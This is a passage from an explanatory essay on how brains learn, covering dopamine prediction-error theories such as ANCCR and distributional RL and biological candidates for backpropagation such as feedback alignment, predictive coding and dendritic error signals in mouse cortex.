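The simplest version of the algorithm learns one number for each state, the average reward to expect. Distributional reinforcement learning instead learns the range of possible rewards, by giving different units different learning rates for rewards that are better or worse than expected. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) gives rules of this kind.

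Suppose a cue brings a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. A unit that learns equally from good and bad surprises settles at a value of 0.5. If it learns three times as fast from good surprises, it settles at 0.75, because a good surprise of 0.25 at triple speed then balances a bad surprise of 0.75. A unit with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. Together, the units' values show that the outcome is uncertain, which the average alone can't show.

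Dabney and colleagues applied this idea to dopamine neurons in 2020. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) notes that the idea explains rodents' dopamine responses better than the classic algorithm does and also improves artificial agents. The paper adds evidence from single neurons in the primate cortex, which differed in how optimistic their predictions were and in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

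Brains also seem to use more than one discount factor, or gamma. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value with a gamma of 0.9, but only 0.1% with a gamma of 0.5. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, proposed that many small learners run in parallel, each with its own gamma. Combined, they discount future rewards steeply at first and more gently later, which is called hyperbolic discounting. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that in rats, dopamine signals reflect longer time horizons in the ventral striatum and shorter ones towards the upper, outer part of the striatum.

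Masset and colleagues (2025) also report several time scales in dopamine signals. A population of neurons that varied in both optimism and time scale could represent how much reward is likely and when. Sousa and colleagues (2025) describe a map of future reward of this kind. All of these findings add detail to temporal-difference learning without replacing it.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe a dopamine signal that reflects errors in predicting actions rather than rewards. Mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go left or right for water. In the rear end of the striatum, called the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This response shrank as the mice learned which way to turn for each sound.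 It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, but it didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. If a mouse had a 70% tendency to go left after a low sound and then goes left, the error is 0.3. Learning from this error strengthens whatever the animal already does. In a computer model, a learner that used only this error never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A learner that combined the error with an ordinary actor and critic improved faster than one with the actor and critic alone, because the error turned their successful choices into habits.

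The mice behaved much like the model. Removing the dopamine supply to the tail of the striatum slowed their learning and lowered their best performance. Temporarily silencing neurons there had no significant effect early in training, but consistently changed the mice's choices once they were right more than about 65% of the time. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats. Greenstreet and colleagues saw this in their own mice too, and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

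Dopamine also responds to mistaken predictions about things of no value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, and found that it tracked errors in these predictions. Chang and colleagues had found that blocking dopamine prevented rats from learning even when the only surprise was a new flavour of equal value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), stimulating dopamine neurons led rats to connect a cue with the event that followed it, but didn't make the cue valuable in itself.

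Given the results with neutral cues, the rats in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment may have gone to the port because the visual cue now made them expect sugar water, rather than because the cue had gained value. If so, dopamine helps to build a model of which events follow which, as well as a record of how good things are.

Others think that dopamine marks how noticeable an event is. In *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) report that new, neutral cues trigger dopamine in mice and that the response fades as the cues become familiar. An error in predicting the cue itself would fade in the same way, so this finding alone doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

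### Learning by looking back from the reward

The most direct challenge to temporal-difference learning comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues propose that when something important happens, animals search their memory for what came before it, rather than waiting to see what follows a cue. This may be easier because a day contains far more possible cues than rewards.

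Suppose a mouse hears a tone 20 times and gets sugar water 10 times, always after a tone. A tone preceded every reward, so the probability that a tone came before a given reward is 1. To predict rewards, the mouse needs the probability that a reward will follow a tone. By Bayes' rule, this is the first probability multiplied by the ratio of rewards to tones, or 1 × 10/20 = 0.5. In this theory, called ANCCR, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

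ANCCR also reproduces the classic results, including blocking, so the older experiments can't decide between the theories. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed 11 tests in which the predictions differ and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. Six of them show the contrast well:

| What the experimenters did | Temporal-difference prediction | ANCCR prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
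| Gave untrained mice sugar water at random times | The dopamine response falls slightly with experience | The response rises | It rose |
| Compared rewards after short and long waits | Larger response after short waits | Larger response after long waits | Larger after long waits |
| Lengthened the delay between cue and reward from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the cue shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
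| Stopped giving the reward | The response to the cue falls to zero as licking stops | The response stays positive | It stayed positive |
| Repeated the cue before the first reward had arrived | The second cue causes a dip | The second cue causes a smaller rise | A smaller rise |
| Trained mice on two cues in a row and suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

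The first test is especially hard to reconcile with the standard theory. Under that theory, the error should be greatest at the start, when the reward is completely unexpected. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't simply needed time to find out that they liked sugar.

Temporal-difference learning could still be consistent with Jeong and colleagues' results, because its predictions depend on how the animal divides time into states, which nobody can observe directly. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every possible set of states and claim only to have refuted the algorithm with the conventional ones. But if the theory's defenders can choose new states after every failure, it predicts very little. The data also conflict on whether the dopamine response shifts gradually backwards from the reward to the cue, as in the worked example. A paper by Amo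 and colleagues from the same year reported this shift, but Jeong and colleagues didn't see it.

Defenders have also designed their own test. Qian and colleagues took a cue that predicted reward and added rewards at other times, either unannounced or after a second cue. If animals look forward, unannounced rewards should weaken the original cue a great deal, because they make reward likely even without it, while rewards after a second cue should weaken it less. If animals look back, both kinds should weaken it by similar amounts, because either way the original cue comes before a smaller share of all rewards. Unannounced rewards weakened the cue more, which supports the forward-looking theory.

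*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026) replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike, since both led to the same reward. Every reward would then still have followed "a cue", which would protect the original association. This explanation is reasonable, but it adds the kind of assumption that critics of temporal-difference learning object to. The evidence from the accumbens circuit makes the older theory harder to abandon, because it is unclear why that circuit would calculate a temporal difference if the brain did not use it.

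### Ten times fewer rewards, the same amount of learning

Namboodiri's laboratory has since tested how learning depends on the time between rewards. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. On average, mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials to learn, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed about 9, so both groups learned in about the same total training time. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the mice that waited longer.

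Under ANCCR, this happens because the animal updates its backward-looking estimate only when a reward arrives, but continuously tracks how often tones and rewards occur. Bayes' rule works only if both calculations cover the same stretch of the past. So if rewards come a tenth as often, each one must change the estimate ten times as much.

The theory also predicts that if experimenters leave out half the rewards, mice will learn twice as much from each remaining one, because the rewards are then twice as far apart. Mice trained this way learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number.

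Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the effect of spacing:

- Mice with 60-second waits but only six trials a day still learned slowly, so fewer rewards per day and more nights' sleep don't explain the difference.
- Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their last trial didn't help either.
- Extra tones that predicted nothing didn't slow learning in mice with 600-second waits.
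- Extra drops of chocolate milk slowed it only slightly, to 12 trials, although a rule based on all rewards predicted about 27.

The rule was less accurate with an hour between trials, when mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. Burke and colleagues also discuss whether the brain might get extra practice by replaying memories during long waits. They think the extra tones count against this, because the tones should have competed for replay but did no harm. They accept, though, that replay favouring rewarded events could be how a brain carries out backward-looking learning.

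Standard temporal-difference models fitted the data badly. Scaling the learning rate by the time between rewards made the fit much closer, though still worse than ANCCR's. Burke and colleagues call this change ad hoc because nothing in temporal-difference learning explains why the learning rate should scale this way. Temporal-difference learning is harder to reconcile with the finding that dopamine responses to the cue appeared after about 25 missing rewards, but dips at the missing reward appeared only after 107. In the standard theory, both come from the same learned value and should develop together.

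The spacing effect also makes it hard to say how few examples animals need. Burke and colleagues randomly assigned mice of a single strain to groups, yet the group with widely spaced examples needed about 9, while the group with closely spaced examples needed 94.

### Dopamine as the size of the step

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) suggests that dopamine determines how much an animal learns from an event, while some other signal determines what it learns. In the worked example, dopamine would be the learning rate of 0.5, not the error. Mice in the study heard a tone and received sweetened water 1.5 seconds after it began. A model that adjusted the mice's actions directly, based on how quickly they collected the water, fitted their improvement better than one that first learned the value of the tone. Such direct learning is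 still reinforcement learning, but it doesn't need a dopamine signal that can be positive or negative.

To separate the two roles, Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, roughly doubling the natural response. One group of mice received this stimulation only on trials when they had licked in anticipation. These mice ended up licking less in advance, although they should have learned to lick more if extra dopamine means "better than expected". A second group received it only on trials without anticipatory licking, and these mice ended up licking more.

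The result makes sense if dopamine sets the learning rate. A mouse that is already licking when the water arrives is doing nearly as well as it can, so random variation mostly makes its performance worse than expected. If the mouse hasn't started licking, variation mostly makes its performance better than expected. Extra dopamine magnifies whatever the mouse learns from the trial, which is mostly discouraging in the first case and encouraging in the second.

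When the light pulses on trials with anticipatory licking were longer and more powerful, the first result reversed and mice licked more, as the error theory predicts. In a separate experiment, stimulation that produced 5.5 times the natural response to a reward made a new cue trigger a dopamine response. Stimulation at 1.4 times the natural response did not, even after about 750 trials. Natural bursts in this task last at most 0.2 seconds. The stimulation in Steinberg and colleagues' blocking experiment lasted one second, so it may have had an effect that dopamine doesn't have at normal levels. However, the licking experiments used only four to six mice per group, and the task was very simple.

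Timing matters for interpreting dopamine in another way too. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that dopamine climbs steadily towards a reward only when the gaps between trials are short compared with the trials. Experimenters who use different timings can therefore see different dopamine patterns.

### One signal for trillions of synapses

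Even if the standard theory is right, it explains only part of how a brain learns. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a 2017 review, describes the error as a single number, or scalar. Dopamine neurons broadcast it widely. It can indicate that things went better than expected, but not which of the human brain's trillions of synapses, the junctions between neurons, should change. Different regions may receive errors about different actions or time scales, but each region still has far more synapses than signals.

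A synapse can narrow the problem by keeping a brief record of its own activity, known as an eligibility trace, and changing only if dopamine arrives before the record fades. Coddington and colleagues' model uses such traces. But many synapses are active just before a reward, including some that had nothing to do with it and some that made it less likely, and the dopamine broadcast strengthens them all. Over many trials these mistakes tend to cancel out, but this takes longer with more synapses, unless each one also receives information about its own contribution to the error.

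## Does the brain do anything like backpropagation?

Backpropagation gives every weight in an artificial network its own signal, unlike the dopamine broadcast. Since the 1980s, many neuroscientists have argued that brains could not do backpropagation. Theorists have answered most of their objections, and in 2026 a team at MIT published evidence that neurons in the mouse cortex receive signals that match their individual roles in a task.

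### Backpropagation through two weights

In a chain with two weights, w1 and w2, an input feeds one hidden neuron through w1, and the hidden neuron feeds an output neuron through w2. Each neuron multiplies what it receives by the connection's weight. With an input of 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, the hidden neuron's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. The target output is 2, and the objective, or loss, is half the squared error, ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5.

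The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. A negative gradient therefore means that the weight should go up. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards:

1. At the output, the gradient is the output minus the target, 1 − 2 = −1.
2. The weight w2 multiplies an activity of 0.5, so its gradient is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
3. The hidden neuron affects the output through w2, so the gradient for its activity is −1 × 2 = −2.
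4. The weight w1 multiplies an input of 1, so its gradient is −2 × 1 = −2.

A direct check gives the same answer. Raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the output to 1.02 and lowers the loss by about 0.02, twice the change in the weight.

The gradient for w2 depends on the hidden neuron's activity and the error at the output, both available where that connection ends. The gradient for w1 also depends on the value of w2, a connection further along. In a deep network, the gradient for an early weight depends on every connection between it and the output.

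### Five objections and the replies

A computer can look up w2 in its memory, but a neuron has no obvious way to find out how strong the synapses at the far end of its output fibre are, because signals cross them in only one direction. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Chemicals do travel back along the fibre, but they move orders of magnitude too slowly, as Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues note in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016). A second set of neurons could carry the errors back, but each return connection would apparently have to match its forward connection exactly and keep matching it as both changed. Most of the proposals below are attempts to solve this problem.

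Another objection is that animals rarely have a teacher who supplies the right answer. *Brains and backprop* gives the reply of Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation. A brain can make its own targets by trying to reconstruct its input, or by predicting one part of the input from the rest. Someone who reads "She scromed him with the frying pan" can tell without a definition that scromming is unpleasant. LLMs learn from unlabelled text in much the same way, so this objection is now much weaker.

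Neurons also communicate in all-or-nothing pulses called spikes, whereas the chain above passes on numbers such as 0.5. Hinton answers that a neuron can fire at random, with its average rate representing the number. The randomness may help by stopping the network from fitting its examples too closely. Lillicrap and colleagues trained a network whose units switched on and off at random. It had three hidden layers of 1,500 units each and misread only 1.8% of handwritten digits in a standard test.

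During backpropagation, the hidden neuron in the chain has two numbers, an activity of 0.5 and a gradient of −2. Critics doubted that one neuron could represent both. Hinton suggested that a neuron's level of activity could represent one number and the activity's rate of change the other. *Brains and backprop* mentions evidence that fits poorly with this suggestion. Some patients with brain damage can recognise that a car has been in two different places but can't see it move, which suggests that separate groups of neurons represent a thing and its change. More recent models avoid the difficulty by representing the error in separate neurons or in a separate part of the same neuron.

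The last objection concerns timing. A computer runs the network forwards, stores every activity, and then passes the errors backwards while the activities stay fixed. An animal keeps seeing and moving while it learns. But separate pathways for activity and error can run at the same time, as they did in Lillicrap and colleagues' network of random units. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) go further in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulating a circuit in which every neuron stays active and every synapse keeps learning.

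### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the return connections don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. If the error in the chain goes back through a random weight of 0.7 instead of the forward weight of 2, the signal for w1 is −1 × 0.7 × 1 = −0.7. This is smaller in magnitude than the true gradient but has the same sign, so w1 still goes up.

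A random feedback weight of −0.7 gives a signal of +0.7, which pushes w1 the wrong way. The network can still learn, because w2 adapts to the feedback. If the steps are small, w1 falls below zero and the output drops to about −1.5. The hidden neuron's activity is now negative, so the ordinary rule for w2 lowers it until it is negative too, matching the sign of the feedback weight. With both weights negative, the output is positive, and it reaches the target of 2 with w1 near −2.1 and w2 near −0.95.

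The same thing happens in larger networks, where each set of weight changes has a direction in a space with many dimensions. Feedback helps as long as its signal is, on average, within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would deliver. In Lillicrap and colleagues' simulations, the angle began near 90 degrees and soon shrank, though it never reached zero. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation, averaged over 20 runs. Its error rate was still only 2.4% after the researchers removed half of the forward and feedback connections at random. In a simpler test, a learner that gave every neuron the same reward signal improved much more slowly than either method.

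These results show that exact copies of the forward weights are unnecessary, at least for tasks this easy. Each hidden neuron still needs its own error signal, with roughly the right sign. Max and colleagues found that their circuit could still learn despite large differences between its ordinary neurons, but that small random offsets in its error neurons, which could flip the sign of an error, ruined learning.

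### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory in which each layer of the cortex predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and separate error neurons represent the difference between prediction and activity. Neural activity and synapse strengths both change to reduce these differences. The change at each synapse depends only on information from the two neurons it joins.

Applied to the chain, this means fixing the input at 1 and the output at its target of 2, and letting the hidden neuron's activity, h, change. Since w1 predicts a hidden activity of 0.5, the error at the hidden neuron is h − 0.5. The error at the output is 2 − 2h. The hidden activity changes until the two errors balance.

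Predictive coding matches backpropagation if the predictions stay at their original values while the activity changes. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, calls this condition the "fixed prediction assumption". Under it, the output error stays at 2 − 1 = 1. This error reaches the hidden neuron through a connection of strength 2, and the hidden activity rises until the hidden neuron's error is 2 × 1 = 2. Each weight then changes by the error of the neuron it leads to times the original activity of the neuron it comes from, which gives 2 × 1 = 2 for w1 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for w2. These are the backpropagation gradients with their signs reversed, as gradient descent requires.

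Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, proved that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation for almost any calculation made of smooth steps without loops, including one that branches. They compare the error to tension in a chain. Backpropagation puts all the tension at the end and moves it back link by link, while predictive coding lets the tension spread until every link holds the right amount. They tested this on a formula combining a tangent, a square root and a sine, and the error neurons quickly settled on the gradients that standard software calculated. Their predictive coding versions of convolutional networks and networks with memory performed as well as versions trained with backpropagation.

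A later commenter on *Brains and backprop* summed up this paper as "Brains = predictive processing = backprop = artificial neural nets". That the cortex does predictive processing is a hypothesis, and predictive processing matches backprop only if the predictions are held fixed, which real neurons may not do. The weight transport problem also returns, because the error reaches the hidden neuron through a copy of w2. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, answer that the forward and return connections change by the same amount. They therefore stay equal if they start equal, and if old strengths slowly decay, connections that start unequal become more alike.

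### Settling first and changing the weights afterwards

Song and colleagues think theorists were wrong to force predictive coding to imitate backpropagation. If the predictions are free to move, the errors in the chain balance when h − 0.5 = 2(2 − 2h), so the hidden activity settles at 0.9. The error is then 0.4 at the hidden neuron and 0.2 at the output, so the first weight changes in proportion to 0.4 and the second in proportion to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

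In prospective configuration, activity first moves towards the pattern that the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change so that the network will produce that pattern unaided. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result.

| Method | Change to w1 | Change to w2 | Angle from backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 | 0.5 | 0° |
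| Feedback alignment with a weight of 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 21.5° |
| Predictive coding with fixed predictions | 2 | 0.5 | 0° |
| Prospective configuration | 0.4 | 0.18 | 10.2° |

The proportions of the weight changes matter more than their sizes, because a learning rate multiplies them all. Every method raises both weights, so an experimenter who could measure two synapses in a brain would need great precision to tell the methods apart.

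They differ more when one hidden neuron affects several outputs. Song and colleagues imagine a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose that sight drives one hidden neuron, which drives both expectations, and that every weight starts at 1. Backpropagation weakens both the connection to the sound and the shared connection from sight. With a learning rate of 0.2, the expected sound falls from 1 to 0.64 and the expected smell from 1 to 0.80, even though the bear predicted the smell correctly.

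Under prospective configuration, the hidden neuron's activity first drops to two thirds. The predicted smell is then too low, and this new error strengthens the connection to the smell in the same step. With a learning rate of 0.5, the expected sound falls to 0.65, about as far as before, but the expected smell falls only to 0.93.

Song and colleagues also tried to explain existing experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, in a single trial, they felt the "blue" force with a red background. This changed how they compensated the next time they saw blue, more than a trial with the "red" force and a blue background did. In Song and colleagues' simulation, the force reactivated a hidden neuron for the blue context, so its connections could change.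 With backpropagation, the neuron stayed inactive because the blue background was absent, so its connections didn't change.

In another experiment, people chose between two options, one of which paid out more often, though which one did so sometimes changed. When a choice failed to pay and the person switched, brain scans showed that the expected value of the new choice had risen. A small network learned this link between the options when trained by prospective configuration, but not when trained by backpropagation.

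Both results fit prospective configuration, but they don't rule out gradients in the brain. Song and colleagues compared prospective configuration with a plain network whose activity could not change after feedback. A brain might use feedback to work out which context it is in, then assign credit by something close to backpropagation. Researchers had already explained these data with models in which people infer a hidden state of the world, so the new theory's advantage is in suggesting how a circuit could make that inference.

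### Errors in dendrites and bursts

Some models use the shape of pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells. These neurons receive input through branches called dendrites. Basal dendrites are near the cell body, and apical dendrites reach towards the brain's surface. Signals from the senses arrive mostly near the cell body, and feedback arrives mostly at the tips of the apical dendrites, so a neuron could keep activity and error signals separate.

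In a typical model, input near the cell body sets the neuron's output while feedback reaches the apical dendrite. Nearby inhibitory neurons cancel the part of the feedback that the local circuit already predicts. The remainder is the neuron's error, and the synapses near the cell body change in proportion to that error and to their own input. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, by Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), measures the angle between the weight changes of a model with separate compartments and those of backpropagation. In a network with many weights, two unrelated sets of changes are almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so a clearly smaller angle is evidence that the two are related.

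In 2021, Payeur and colleagues published a related proposal that uses bursts, or rapid groups of spikes. Input near the cell body determines how often the neuron fires, and apical input makes a spike more likely to turn into a burst. Synapses strengthen when bursts are more common than usual and weaken when they are rarer. One output fibre can then carry both the neuron's activity and an error signal.

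Max and colleagues object that dendritic models need inhibitory neurons to copy the activity of pyramidal neurons exactly, which is unlikely because each inhibitory neuron receives input from many cells. When they simulated two such models, learning got worse when errors had to cross more than two areas of cortex. Their own circuit represents errors in neurons in the cortex's upper layers and activity in separate neurons in the deeper layers. Experimenters have recorded upper-layer neurons that respond to a mismatch between what an animal expects and what happens, which supports this arrangement. But the circuit uses smooth firing rates instead of spikes, and its error neurons must send negative signals, which real neurons can't do directly.

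### A test in mouse cortex

In an ordinary task, researchers don't know whether a particular neuron should become more or less active, so they can't recognise the right teaching signal for it. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by designing a task in which they chose each neuron's role.

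Mark Harnett's team at MIT picked eight or ten neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area near the midline towards the back of the brain, and split them at random into two equal groups. A microscope recorded their activity, and a computer used it to turn a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the "plus" neurons turned the pattern towards horizontal, which earned the mouse sugar water, and activity in the "minus" neurons turned it away. Each trial lasted up to 28 seconds. The team set the target so that a mouse's untrained activity would reach it about half the time.

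Six mice trained for 14 days. They succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the last six. They improved mainly by reducing the activity of the minus neurons, while the plus neurons stayed about as active as before.

Francioni and colleagues used a fluorescent marker of activity to compare each neuron's signal near the cell body with its signal further up the apical dendrite. The two usually rose together, so the team measured whether the dendritic signal was larger or smaller than expected from the signal near the cell body. If the brain broadcast a single error signal, dendrites in both groups should respond the same way when the pattern moved closer to the target, whereas if each neuron received its own signal, the two groups should respond in opposite ways.

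| Dendritic signal compared with what the cell body predicted (in standard deviations) | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
| Plus neurons | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| Minus neurons | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The groups responded in opposite ways in all six mice. The pattern also held among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active while the error rose and while it fell, so it doesn't simply reflect how active the cells were.

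But the effect is small, with the groups differing by about 0.15 standard deviations in each condition. The 292 plus and 240 minus measurements taken while the error was falling must include many from the same neurons, because the six mice had at most 30 neurons of each kind. A computer program using the dendritic signals of all the recorded neurons together could predict whether a trial was about to succeed with 57% accuracy, compared with 49% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

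In a second set of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons that dampen the apical dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn, with success rates of 51% early in training and 56% later, neither significantly better than chance. This suggests that learning depends on the dendritic signals, but the light also cut activity near the cell bodies by about four fifths. The researchers reset the target to allow for this, so the mice could still succeed by chance. Even so, the drop in activity may have prevented learning, rather than the loss of the dendritic signals.

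The team released these figures in a January 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the study on 25 February 2026, according to MIT. Harnett calls it the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals. Francioni and colleagues caution that the dendritic signals followed changes in the error, not the error itself as in standard backpropagation. They add that the signals might help control activity from moment to moment without causing learning at the synapses. The recordings also don't show where the signals come from, which could be higher areas of the cortex, chemicals such as dopamine or the local circuit.

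Another experiment on deep pyramidal neurons gives reason to think that these signals may control activity. Scheib et al. (2026) compared movement errors that an animal corrected with errors it didn't, and found that a distinct kind of activity in the apical dendrites accompanied the corrections during learning. A signal that appears after a mistake may therefore be part of the next movement rather than a signal that changes synapses. The mice in the MIT experiment were also continuously adjusting their activity while they watched the screen.

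### More than one rule within a neuron

A network trained by backpropagation normally applies one learning rule to all its weights. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) found two rules within single neurons in the cortex's upper layers. Synapses on apical dendrites tended to strengthen when they were active together with their neighbours, while those on basal dendrites tended to strengthen when they were active as the neuron fired. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, basal synapses strengthened less but apical ones were unaffected.

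Komiyama told UC San Diego that the discovery fundamentally changes how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. The finding counts against models in which every synapse on a neuron follows the same rule. But neither rule includes an explicit error signal, so the experiment doesn't show what makes a synapse change in a useful direction. The error signal might arrive through neighbouring synapses or through the neuron's firing. If so, both rules could be part of a larger method that approximates a gradient.

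Fear learning also affects the two kinds of dendrite differently. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) found in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* that after mice learned to fear a sound, it produced larger responses in the apical dendrites of auditory neurons, but not in the basal ones. *Reinforcement Learning Recruits Somata and Apical Dendrites* reports that rewards activated apical dendrites in the touch area of the cortex when mice were doing a pole-detection task, but not when they were pressing a lever, a task they had already mastered. So the signal to these dendrites isn't just a broadcast of every reward. It could still be the same for every neuron in the area, and only an experiment like MIT's can show whether it differs from one neuron to the next.

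### Gradient, backpropagation or neither?

The claim that brains do "something like backpropagation" can mean that they follow a gradient, or that they also calculate it the way backpropagation does. In a loose sense, anything that improves with practice follows a gradient on average, including a learner that uses a single reward signal broadcast to all its neurons. The more interesting claim is that each neuron gets information about its own contribution, so that its synapses follow the gradient more closely than a broadcast would allow. The MIT experiment supports this claim because the dendritic signals had opposite signs in neurons with opposite roles. But the experiment covered a few neurons in one brain area and one artificial task, and the researchers recorded activity without measuring how individual synapses changed.

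The evidence for backpropagation itself is weaker. Backpropagation would require errors to pass from layer to layer, each multiplied by the strength of the forward connections, and Francioni and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether the signals they found travel between layers. A gradient could also come from another method. As a commenter on *Brains and backprop* explains, the gradients in a network are the solution to a set of linear equations. In the chain, one equation sets the output's gradient to −1 and another sets the hidden neuron's gradient to twice the output's. Backpropagation solves these equations in order, starting from the output, but there are many other ways to solve them, and several, such as predictive coding with fixed predictions, work on all the equations at once.

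The brain may also learn in a way that differs from backpropagation. In prospective configuration, neural activity first settles into a pattern, and synapses then change to match it. Francioni and colleagues say their results also fit target propagation, which gives each neuron a target activity instead of an error. Max and colleagues cite an analysis by Aceituno and colleagues of recordings from deep pyramidal neurons. The recordings were a better fit for models in which teaching signals strongly alter a neuron's activity than for models in which the signals barely disturb it, which are closer to backpropagation.

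These possibilities partly overlap. Max and colleagues' circuit has a setting for how strongly errors affect a neuron's activity, and turning it up moves the circuit from something like backpropagation towards learning from targets. Song and colleagues explain that when a predictive coding network changes its weights while its activity is still settling, the first changes match backpropagation and the later ones match prospective configuration. Different brain areas could use different settings. Even if brains don't follow the gradient that backpropagation calculates, engineers may already know their learning algorithm, since researchers can already run prospective configuration and target propagation on a computer.

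## How much do brains owe to inherited wiring and inherited goals?

Whatever rule changes a brain's synapses acts on circuits that existed before the animal had learned anything. The genome supplies the plan for those circuits, as well as drives such as hunger and fear, which determine what the animal finds rewarding. If a brain's intelligence comes mostly from these inherited circuits and drives, an ordinary learning algorithm might be enough for the rest.

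### A type of learning for each structure

Doya (1999), in *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?*, proposed that the brain's main structures differ in how they learn rather than in what they are for. Evidence was growing that the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, which neuroscientists had long treated as organs of movement, also contribute to thinking. In his account, the cerebellum does supervised learning, the basal ganglia do reinforcement learning, and the cortex does unsupervised learning, which means finding regularities in its input without right answers or rewards.

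The cerebellum's wiring is well suited to learning from errors. Each of its Purkinje cells receives about 200,000 parallel fibres, which carry sensory information and motor commands, and a single climbing fibre, which signals errors. When a person's eyes lag behind a moving dot, for example, the image slips across the retina and climbing fibres fire. The parallel-fibre synapses active at that moment then weaken. The change at each synapse depends on the error multiplied by the input, which is gradient descent for a network with one layer of adjustable weights.

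Such a network doesn't need backpropagation, because the error arrives at the cell whose synapses have to change. A single layer can't learn much from raw signals, but a huge number of granule cells recombine the signals before they reach the Purkinje cells. Doya acknowledged that researchers still disagreed about whether weakening these synapses is the main way the cerebellum learns.

In the basal ganglia, the direction of learning depends on dopamine. If a cortical signal arrives while a neuron in the striatum is active, the synapse weakens at ordinary dopamine levels but strengthens if a burst of dopamine comes at the same time. Doya also reports a version of the actor-critic theory in which small patches of the striatum, called striosomes, estimate value, and the tissue around them selects actions. The striosomes send their output to the dopamine neurons, which is consistent with their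 role as the critic.

The cortex has six layers and dense recurrent connections. Its synapses strengthen when an input coincides with the neuron's response and weaken when it doesn't. Doya models this as a network that learns without labeled inputs. The network's activity settles into a pattern that can reconstruct the input with as few active neurons as possible.

Textbook accounts now add the hippocampus, which Doya's scheme leaves out. It stores memories of particular places and events, gives similar experiences distinct patterns of activity so that they aren't confused, and can recover a whole memory from a fragment.

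Later research has blurred the division. *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum* (Bostan and Strick, 2018) reviews evidence that the two structures are connected below the cortex, whereas neuroscientists used to think they communicated only through it. A structure may also use several teaching signals. Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum reflects errors about actions rather than reward. *The contribution of the basal ganglia and cerebellum to motor learning* (2023) proposes that motivational circuits through the basal ganglia learn from success at the task, while motor circuits learn from features of the movement, such as its novelty. This would explain why people in some experiments keep adjusting their movements after they have stopped making errors.

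The cortex is the poorest fit. The neuron-specific signals that the MIT team found in mice suggest that something trains it. In *Consensus Paper: Towards a Systems-Level View of Cerebellar Function*, James Houk suggests that the basal ganglia discover goals by reinforcement, the cerebellum learns by supervision how to pursue them, and both then train the cortex, which gradually takes over what they have learned.

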